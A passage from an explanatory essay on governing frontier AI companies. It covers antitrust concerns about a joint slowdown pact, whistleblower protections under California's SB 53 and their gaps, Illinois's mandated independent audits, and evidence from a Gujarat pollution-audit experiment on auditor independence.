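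Adam Smith would have understood the subscribers' suspicion, because companies that slow down together can spend less on research and go on charging for the models they already have. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers defended an ethics code that kept engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Companies usually face less legal risk when they ask the government for a rule that binds everyone, because US law generally protects joint appeals to lawmakers. The employees' letter is therefore a safer route than a private pact. It is also fairer, because people outside the industry would have a say in the rule.

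The suit also shows that people outside the companies want different things. A subscriber may want a better chatbot next year, while a neighbour may fear a catastrophe. A pact would be easier to defend to both of them if it limited only training that outside testers had judged dangerous than if the companies wrote and policed it themselves.

### What the law can add

*A Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help its signatories much, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report breaches of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure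 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. If an employee who sues shows that a report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

Like the women in the Southampton experiment, a worried researcher may expect her colleagues to blame her for disloyalty. SB 53 cannot stop them from disliking her, but it helps her a good deal by making it risky for the company to dismiss her.

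The events at OpenAI show the act's limits. The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists, whom the people who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements went to. Leike's complaint that products had come before safety describes a general decline and might not count as a specific danger. The act also leaves out contractors and most employees whose jobs have nothing to do with risk, though an engineer or an accountant may be the first to notice a problem. Anthropic's policy goes further in one respect. The company promises not to impose any agreement that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, though this is a company promise rather than a legal right.

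Auditors can ask for information that whistleblowers may never happen to see. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because these audits are required, they do not depend on a brave employee or on a company's invitation, which METR's investigation and AISI's tests needed.

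Formal independence may not be enough, however. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported that dirty factories met the standard. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the standard, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems, so the difference came mainly from the rules rather than the auditors' characters.

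Auditing AI companies will be harder than measuring smoke, and few people outside the companies know how to do it. Anthropic says in its policy that no well-established organisations yet exist for the kind of outside review it wants. The first auditors under the Illinois law will probably include people who used to work for the companies they inspect or have friends there.
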